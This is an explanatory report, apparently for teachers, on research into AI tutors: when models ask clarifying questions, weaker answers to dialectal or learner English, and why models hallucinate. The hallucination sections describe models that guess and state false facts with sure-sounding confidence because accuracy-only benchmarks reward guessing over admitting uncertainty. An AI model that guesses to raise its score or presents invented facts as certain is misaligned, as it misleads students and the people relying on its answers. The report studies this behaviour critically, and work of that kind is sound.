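*p* × (cost of a wrong reading) > cost of the question,

where *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong and the question would settle the matter. Say a misread question wastes five minutes of a student's time and a clarifying question takes twenty seconds. Then asking pays off once *p* is above about 7%. If the class is doing subtraction, "What is the difference between 8 and 5?" falls below that. The question about Cromwell is probably well above it when the model knows nothing about the course, and the cost of a wrong reading is much higher if the student doesn't notice it.

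Another, less obvious drawback of clarifying questions is that people may then check the reply less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 adults everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and a prepared reply from an assistant. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied, but spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the replies that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% for the others.

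They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it hadn't (43%). They may have assumed that the assistant had handled that part properly because they had just explained what they wanted. But this group also accepted more of the correct replies (76% against 61%), so clarifying questions didn't make people worse at everything. The participants were not students, and the researchers planted the mistakes. Still, a student who has answered an AI tutor's questions may check its explanation less carefully.

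Teachers often ask questions to find out what a student thinks, too. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) compared real tutoring conversations with AI-simulated ones. The real conversations centred on questions and students' answers, whereas in the simulated ones the tutor gave detailed explanations and the student briefly agreed. A tutor that asks "What have you got so far?" may clear up an ambiguity it hadn't noticed.

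### Training models to ask at the right moment

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings and similar tasks. In each one, the assistant had to resolve an ambiguity to succeed. The model earned one reward for putting its private reasoning and its question in the required format, and another when a second language model judged the question relevant, clear, specific and useful.

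The trained model completed 46.2% of its tasks with a simulated customer, up from 25.6%. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 completed 44.1%. The average conversation also fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because one good question early avoided several corrections later. A simpler method that contrasted successful conversations with ones where the assistant failed to ask did almost as well, at 45.7%, so the choice of examples may matter more than the training method.

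The training did not penalise needless questions, and both training and testing drew on the same set of booking conversations. Unlike a customer booking a table for three, a confused student often doesn't know what they want.

Teaching a model when to ask has proved harder than teaching it to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let their trained Llama 2 choose, it asked for clarification on about 56% of questions. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at spotting questions it could already answer correctly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a newer method that rewards the decision to ask separately from the usefulness of the question. Rewarding only usefulness produced good questions but too few of them, while rewarding only the decision produced more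 questions that achieved less. Combining the rewards worked best, though the tests again used small models and a cooperative simulated user.

### Training models to list the readings

A model can also answer each reading separately instead of asking which was meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the paper's model lists both readings and gives a result for each.

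Researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, using different rewards for ambiguous and clear questions. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model gives, so a response with two of three valid answers gets a reward of 2/3. For a clear question, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so adding an unnecessary alternative to the right answer lowers the reward to 1/2. The training data needs only the valid answers, so nobody has to write out the possible interpretations of each question.

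With a detailed prompt alone, the model found every valid answer for 45.5% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text. After training, it did so for 61.0%. On ambiguous database requests like the one about films, the share rose from 3.8% to 74.1%. Human judges agreed in about 90% of cases that the model's stated reading of a question explained the answer given with it.

The drawback appears on clear questions. When the question was about a passage, the trained model included the right answer 91% of the time, but only 41% of the answers it gave were correct. A student who asked a clear question would often have to pick the right answer out of a list, which someone just learning the topic may not be able to do.

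Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with an earlier system that asks clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer to the expected ones, scoring 83.0 against 75.1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The two systems used different underlying models, so listing the readings may not explain the gap.

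## Do models serve students worse when their English is non-native or dialectal?

A student who is learning English might type, "Why it become negative again?" A teacher would treat this as the same question as "Why does it become negative again?", but a language model receives different tokens for each version, so it computes different probabilities for its reply.

On most tests, models give somewhat worse replies to non-native or dialectal English. Dialect typically lowers a model's accuracy on questions by a few percentage points, and this still happens with some fairly recent models. However, nearly all the evidence comes from text that software has altered, and very little comes from messages that students wrote.

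### Why rare wording changes the answer

A misspelling causes trouble when the program splits text into tokens, because "meltde", unlike "melted", breaks into pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one typo in every tenth word of questions from four reasoning tests. When the typos mimicked hitting a neighbouring key, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

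Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" made the questions longer but hardly affected the four smaller open models that the researchers studied in detail, so length was not the cause. The broken tokens changed these models' input and also drew attention away from the words that mattered. Repairing only the attention lowered accuracy in three of the four models. Repairing both the tokens and the attention recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four.

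These figures probably overstate the harm to a message whose meaning is still clear, because some of the typos were in numbers. A typo that turns 14 into 41 changes the problem itself, and no reader could recover the original. On school-level maths problems that the open models had first answered correctly, swapping two characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time when it wasn't.

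Dialect is different because the individual words are mostly familiar to a model and only their combination is rare. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting questions in a dialect raised their perplexity. Singaporean English had the largest rise and also the largest overall loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that models do worse on wording that was rare in their training data, but it doesn't prove it.

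### Which parts of fluency matter?

A student can spell badly and still explain clearly what they want, or write correct sentences that don't add up to a clear request. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate these skills. Their dataset, FABLE, uses a rubric for essays by English learners, which gives a score from 1 to 4 for each of five things:

- content, meaning how relevant and well developed the ideas are
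- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use, meaning grammar and sentence construction
- mechanics, meaning spelling, punctuation and capital letters

The researchers started with requests for writing help that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese. They had a language model translate each request into English several times, at different levels of the five skills. One version at the lowest level begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The dataset has 190,911 English versions. In September 2026, the researchers reported how 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had answered a random sample of 5,000 of them.

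The models did not copy spelling and grammar errors into their replies. But prompts with weaker organisation and vocabulary tended to get replies that were weaker in the same ways. A student who asks for help with a letter might therefore get one that is spelled correctly but poorly organised. The finding about organisation and vocabulary is less secure than the one about spelling and grammar, because it rests on three models, none larger than about 20 billion parameters.

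Fluency also affected the overall quality of the replies. Each one-point rise in a skill went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 in reply quality, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). For comparison, making the model ten times larger went with a rise of about 0.21.

A student would hardly notice the effect of being one level lower on one skill, but learners are often weak in several. The analysis covers four skills, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. If the effects add up, a student one level lower on all four would get replies that score 0.26 to 0.46 points lower, a bigger drop than from switching to a model a tenth of the size. The gap between the lowest and highest levels on all four would be roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, where one point is the difference between an "average" reply and a "good" one.

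The method leaves some doubt about these numbers. Human checkers rated 100 of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some had lost part of it. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55). The scoring model also compared each reply with a clean translation of the original request, not the version the answering model received. A reply therefore probably lost marks for missing details that a weak translation had left out.

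Zhou and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the way a request develops. Content and mechanics had the largest effects on reply quality, so spelling and punctuation seem to matter, even though models don't reproduce the errors. Grammar looks less important, and in a second comparison, which used pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

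The study also scored only the first reply. A student can ask again, but has to spend time and English on it.

### What dialect does to accuracy

A dialect has its own consistent grammar. In African American English, for example, "She always be studying" correctly describes a habit. Pan and colleagues used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions according to the documented rules of six English dialects, and left the answers unchanged. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which were already small or fairly old models when they published the results in October 2025.

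The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy dropped on questions it had answered correctly in standard American English. One test has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, and the other covers 57 subjects.

| Model | African American English, yes-or-no | African American English, 57 subjects | Singaporean English, yes-or-no | Singaporean English, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
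| Gemma 2B | 14.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 11.2 |

On a third test, of school science questions, no drop for these two dialects was larger than 3.6 points.

The drops in the table look worse than the overall disadvantage because they count only questions that the model first got right, so accuracy could not rise. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, and almost any rewording would lose a few of them. Gemma 2B, for example, lost 21.6 points on the 57-subject test in Singaporean English. But its score on the whole test was 34.1% in both versions (guessing would give about 25%), because it also got some questions right that it had previously got wrong, which offset the losses.

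Across all the questions, GPT-4o mini lost about 2 points in African American English and 3 in Singaporean English. These losses are a fairer estimate than the larger figures of how much worse the model would serve a student overall. The larger figures still matter to an individual student, who may get a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly when a classmate worded it differently.

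Three constructions caused much of the drop: "y'all", leaving out "is" before a noun ("She a teacher"), and using "it" where standard English has "there" ("It's a test today"). Each accounted for at least 45% of the drop on questions where it could occur. Leaving out "the" rarely made a difference.

Tests that use software-made dialect may understate the problem. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American English written by people lowered models' accuracy more than the software's version did. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses real text from 17,479 tweets to study how models continue dialect. All six open-weight models tested tended to continue the tweets in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A student who asks a model to continue a story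 could find that a character's voice has changed.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Some newer models still answer less accurately when questions are worded in certain varieties of English. In *Lost in the Request* (October 2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested three newer models as email assistants. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of questions about an email archive correctly in their original wording. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points in Singaporean English, 2.7 in Nigerian and Black South African English, and 3.9 in Indian English. GPT-5.4 mini lost 6 points in Singaporean English. Kimi K2.6 had no statistically significant loss in any of the four varieties, although it scored slightly lower than Terra on the original questions. So the model with the best overall score may not have the smallest gap.

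The researchers also wrote versions with grammatical slips like those of a learner. Terra scored 1.8 points lower on the email questions with these versions, which could be chance. Scores fell more when the assistant had to carry out tasks with software tools, by 9.3 points with the slips and 14.7 with Indian English. That test has only 50 conversations, so the figures are rough. With the slips, the assistant's errors were mostly steps it should have taken but left out.

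Chen and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case by applying the dialect rules at full strength. Real writers use these features less densely, which would make the true loss smaller, but research on human-written dialect suggests it could be larger. The study did not include African American English or the leading models of late 2026, and it is still unclear how well those models handle dialect.

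### Other languages of instruction

Some students will prefer to use a language other than English. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on identifying misconceptions, choosing feedback and tutoring a simulated student. Scores averaged 70.9% in English, 67.4% in Arabic, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu. Two of the weaker models caused much of the drop in Telugu. The researchers translated the material by machine, so poor translation may explain part of every gap.

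Even among major European languages, a model may answer a question correctly in one and wrongly in another. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open-weight models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. Average accuracy ranged from 51% in English and French to 45% in Dutch. Answers can also be less stable in languages with little training text. When *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in maths problems, the typical drop in accuracy was almost three times as large in Twi, a language of Ghana, as in Chinese.

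The strongest models have narrowed some of these gaps. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the facts about a language that a teacher needs for early reading lessons. Leading models scored above 90% for both English and Kiswahili. But Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a phone or tablet, scored 91.7% for English and 51.9% for Kiswahili. The questions about the two languages differ, so the gap is approximate. All the questions were also written in English, so a high score doesn't show that a model can teach in Kiswahili.

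### A class with several first languages

Students learning English don't always write to a chatbot in English. For *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 14,863 messages that 133 Korean students aged 13 and 14 sent to a writing assistant in English lessons. The assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo and later GPT-4o mini. About 42% of the messages were in English, 26% in Korean, and 32% in a mix of the two.

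The assistant sometimes misread sentences built on Korean grammar, which often leaves out the subject. In one case, a student wrote a correct Korean sentence that needed a different word order in English. The assistant started with the English for "many" and didn't explain the word order. The study did not compare these messages with standard English versions, so it can't show how much the wording itself disadvantaged the students.

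The evidence gives teachers little reason to make learners perfect their grammar before asking a question. It makes more sense for learners to check numbers and key terms, and to say what they are working on and what they want to know. Automatic correction doesn't reliably help. When Zhu and colleagues ran a spell-checker on the misspelled questions, Llama 3.1 8B did better in two of four conditions and worse in the other two.

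A student who doesn't know an English word could write it in their first language, if the model handles that language well. Teachers can check this by trying some typical questions first, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. This is especially important with a small or free model. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that hints in English can help, but the best language for the model's replies depends on both the student's language and the model.

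Telling the model that a student is an English learner can backfire. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o, comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students. When the prompt said the writer was an English learner, the feedback on the same essays used words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. A teacher who wants simpler feedback could ask for short sentences and comments on the argument first, without describing the student, though the study didn't test this.

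None of these studies took questions that school students had written in a dialect or as English learners, rewrote them in standard English, and compared how often a current model answered each version correctly. They also don't show whether somewhat weaker replies lead to less learning. A school could try the comparison with a few dozen of its own students' messages, running each version several times because replies vary.

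## Why do models guess, and why do their guesses sound sure?

Even a clearly worded question can still get a wrong answer if the model lacks the fact and answers anyway. In November 2025, researchers asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A good answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain, which has those initials, or "I don't know".

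The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that grew out of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to certain falsehoods even if the training text contains no mistakes, and that the tests developers use to compare models then favour the ones that guess.

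### Facts without a pattern

English spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough English can spell correctly in a sentence it has never seen. Birthdays don't, so training on a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out yours. A pretrained model has learned that a date comes after "was born on", and it can produce a well-formed one without any basis for choosing it.

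*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai as an example. The researchers asked an openly available model for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The same difference helps explain why wrong answers read so well. Grammar and politeness appear throughout the training text, so a model learns them almost perfectly, even when it has learned nothing about the date from that text.

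### Why writing only true statements is hard

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors.

Any language model can do the judging task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers set a cutoff at 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements, and count a statement as valid if its probability is above the cutoff. A model that wrote only true statements would give the false ones no probability, so it would never accept a false statement. If a model sorts statements badly, it must also write some false ones. The exact result is

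error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The error rate is the chance that the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it classifies wrongly. |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text contain statements above the cutoff.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mix. Each false statement appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|*E*|), so accepting one adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the model's misclassification rate. But the model accepts a statement only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|*E*|, so each falsehood it accepts adds at least twice as much to the rate at which it writes false statements.

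The model can also reject true statements because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the model's output falls below the cutoff about as often as the training text does. True statements below the cutoff have a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, since each has a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be false.

The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half of the mix, and δ is zero. Under the bound, the model must write a wrong date at least 363 times in 364. It actually does so 364 times in 365, and both rates are about 99.7%.

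The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that there is a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. Real training text contains mistakes, which would probably raise the error rate. The bound is also useful only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions.

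A finished assistant can escape the bound by letting δ grow. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never writes a falsehood, but its output no longer resembles the training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. It accepts that no model will answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer.

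### What facts that appear once reveal

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from a training collection, even though nobody can list them. Suppose a librarian writes down the author of each returned book, and one entry in five is a name that appears only once on the list. Then about one in five of the next returns will be by an author who isn't on the list yet.

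Kalai and colleagues apply it to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The paper's summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With δ at zero, the correction terms lower that guaranteed minimum to 18% for 100 million examples and to just under 8% for one million.

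The errors come from facts the model has never seen. The proof allows a model to memorise every fact it has seen, including those that appear only once. It uses the number of facts that appear once only to estimate how many the model has not seen.

Country capitals appear so often in training text that *s* is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Much of a school syllabus is probably like this. The date of a major battle is on thousands of web pages, but the year a village school opened may be on one or none. A student doing a local history project is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than a student revising for an exam.

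But a model can still make errors when *s* is low. Most publications are mentioned many times, yet models have been well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models have also miscounted the letters in a word because they receive tokens rather than letters. More training text would not necessarily fix errors of this kind.

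### How test scores reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of the 100 questions on a test. If it guesses on the other 30, with a 20% chance of being right each time, it adds on average six right answers and 24 wrong ones.

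| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The model that guesses scores higher when errors carry no penalty, even though nearly a quarter of its answers are false, but it scores 18 points lower than the other model when a point is deducted for each error.

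The right penalty depends on how sure a model ought to be before it answers. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is right and *L* the penalty for an error. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the scorer sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

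*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. In the table's example, a penalty of a quarter of a point would cancel the benefit of guessing, because 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The researchers reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses real users' requests and grades each reply out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

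Scoring models on accuracy alone can hide how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and declined to answer most of the others. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini guessed instead of declining and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

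### Telling a model what an error costs

The paper proposes writing the scoring rule into each question, as some human exams do, which the researchers call an open rubric. To test it, they added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, it replied "I don't know".

The table gives results without a stated rubric. The shares of wrong answers follow from the paper's published scores.

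| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. When errors carried no penalty, the rubric included an instruction always to answer, and the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

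Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With one point off per error, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 out of 100 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 43 to 46. With three or nine points off, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They usually abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

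These experiments show that scoring rules can make a cautious model look worse, but the researchers didn't train models under different rules and compare them, so it remains unclear whether the rules caused models to guess. Three of the four authors work or worked for OpenAI, which, as a developer, has some interest in an explanation that centres on shared tests rather than on developers' own decisions about what to train for.

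The paper acknowledges that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Its scoring also has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1713", which a teacher would often want a student to see.

Checking whether a model's answers agree won't catch a mistake the model repeats. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested a related kind of consistency in ten models by asking each to produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then asking it whether its output was valid. The more consistent models also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This is a correlation in one field, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as independent evidence.

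### Probability, stated confidence and tone

A student who reads "The treaty was signed in 1713" may assume that the model is sure. But a model's "confidence" can mean several things, and they need not match:

- Internal probability is what the network computes for each possible token. It might give "1713" a probability of 0.4 and "1714" a probability of 0.3.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "about 90%". The model generates this figure as text, and nothing forces it to equal 0.4.
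- Tone is the wording of the answer. A plain statement sounds certain whether the probability behind it was 0.4 or 0.99.

Chat assistants normally show only the wording of an answer. A student could ask the model how confident it is as a percentage, but that number is useful only if the model is well calibrated. Researchers test calibration by grouping a model's answers by confidence and checking whether, for example, about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right.

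Good calibration doesn't make a model accurate. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a student decide which answers to check. Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a model that invents every answer and always reports 0% confidence. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a student who ignores the percentages will still be misled.

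Pretraining encourages a form of calibration, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Post-training can worsen this calibration, as measured by δ, while making the model more honest. For example, when an assistant learns to reply "I don't know" instead of picking a random birthday, its output moves away from the training text.

Post-trained models can also be overconfident, which is the more serious problem for students. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. All four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right. Models have also done poorly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models also state their confidence. When Kalai and colleagues checked the results in mid-2025, most models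 had calibration errors above 70%, and all had answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

Raters' preference for complete answers may add to this overconfidence, but these results don't show that it does, because none of them come from comparing the same model before and after post-training.

Missing caveats can make even a mostly accurate answer sound too sure. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on 22 of the questions that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and sometimes gave outdated information as current. A student in Cardiff could get an answer that is correct for England, with no sign that the rules in Wales are different.

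### When a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, for the process that determines whether it answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the model's computations and identifies features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts.

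They found that the model declines to answer by default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes their explanation that questions about something the model knows activate features that inhibit this default, so the model answers. Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude* reproduces Anthropic's examples, in which the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan because a "known answer" feature suppresses the refusal, but declines one about an unknown person called Michael Batkin.

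The process can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Suppose a student asks what mark Marie Curie got in a school chemistry test. Her name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal. If the network has no information about the mark, it still computes probabilities for possible marks, and the program picks one. On this account, a model may be more likely to invent an obscure detail about a famous person than about an unknown one.

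This explanation comes from one small model released before 2026, and it can't cover every case. For example, PGGB is not a well-known abbreviation, but three larger assistants still expanded it.

### What an irrelevant detail does to a hard problem

A model can also sound sure when its reasoning has gone wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested this on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one checkable answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem that included a red herring, a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, and another model marked the answers against a worked solution.

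Without the red herring, the models got 58.7% of the answers right on average, and the best got 83.4%. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the exception barely changed.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but it did not make the red herring any less harmful. Models that reason before answering did not clearly lose fewer points either:

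| Type of model | Without red herring | With red herring | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. That is fair for the drop in points, where the differences could be due to chance. But the models that reason by default started with more right answers and lost about a sixth of them, while the models with no reasoning mode lost nearly a third of theirs.

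Adding a red herring to the problem hardly changed how often the final answer followed from the written reasoning (84.6%, compared with 85.9% without it), but the share of explanations with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. A student who checks only whether each step leads to the next could easily miss the error, because it often comes at the start, when the model misidentifies the kind of problem.

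Asking a model the same question again may not help. When the question included a red herring, models without a reasoning mode became slightly more likely to repeat the same answer, while models that reason by default became slightly less likely to.

Akimitsu didn't measure the models' stated confidence, although the paper's title suggests that they became more confident. In a separate step, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). It is safer to conclude that the models didn't rate these versions as harder, even though they got more of them wrong.

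The difficulty ratings were generally a weak guide to accuracy. Models got about 67% right on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest. They could pick out the hardest problems but couldn't separate the easy ones from the moderately easy ones. The red herring also reduced accuracy most on the problems rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models got many of the hardest problems wrong even without the red herring, so their accuracy on those couldn't fall.

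School word problems often contain irrelevant details, sometimes on purpose. Akimitsu's figures don't show how often a model would fail on these problems, because the ones tested were much harder than school work. A teacher could check by adding an unneeded sentence to a few problems and comparing the model's answers with and without it.

### Confident answers to the wrong reading

Developers want to attach a reliable confidence score to each answer. Some methods use token probabilities, some check whether repeated answers agree, and others ask the model how sure it is. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well 16 such methods work when the question is unclear.

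They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one correct answer. The second had several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for more, so a model got credit only if it asked for clarification.

The researchers then measured how well each method ranked good replies above bad ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. The figures are averages over five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1.

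| Source of the confidence score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 methods did worse when ambiguous questions were added. The best method on clear questions, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning, fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

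For example, a model asked ten times why Cromwell was important may describe Thomas Cromwell every time. The answers agree and their probabilities may be high, so the confidence score is high too. But the score applies only to the facts about Thomas, and the student may have meant Oliver. The question about the Civil War can cause the opposite problem, because a model that knows both factions may name the Royalists five times and the Parliamentarians five times. Every answer is right, but a method based on agreement would count the split as uncertainty.

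A single low score also can't show whether the model should look up a fact, ask what the student meant, or give one of several correct answers.

### How often do late-2026 models make things up?

The answer depends heavily on the definition. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

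wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false. The paper describes it as a measure of how readily a model guesses.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

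These published figures are enough to work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

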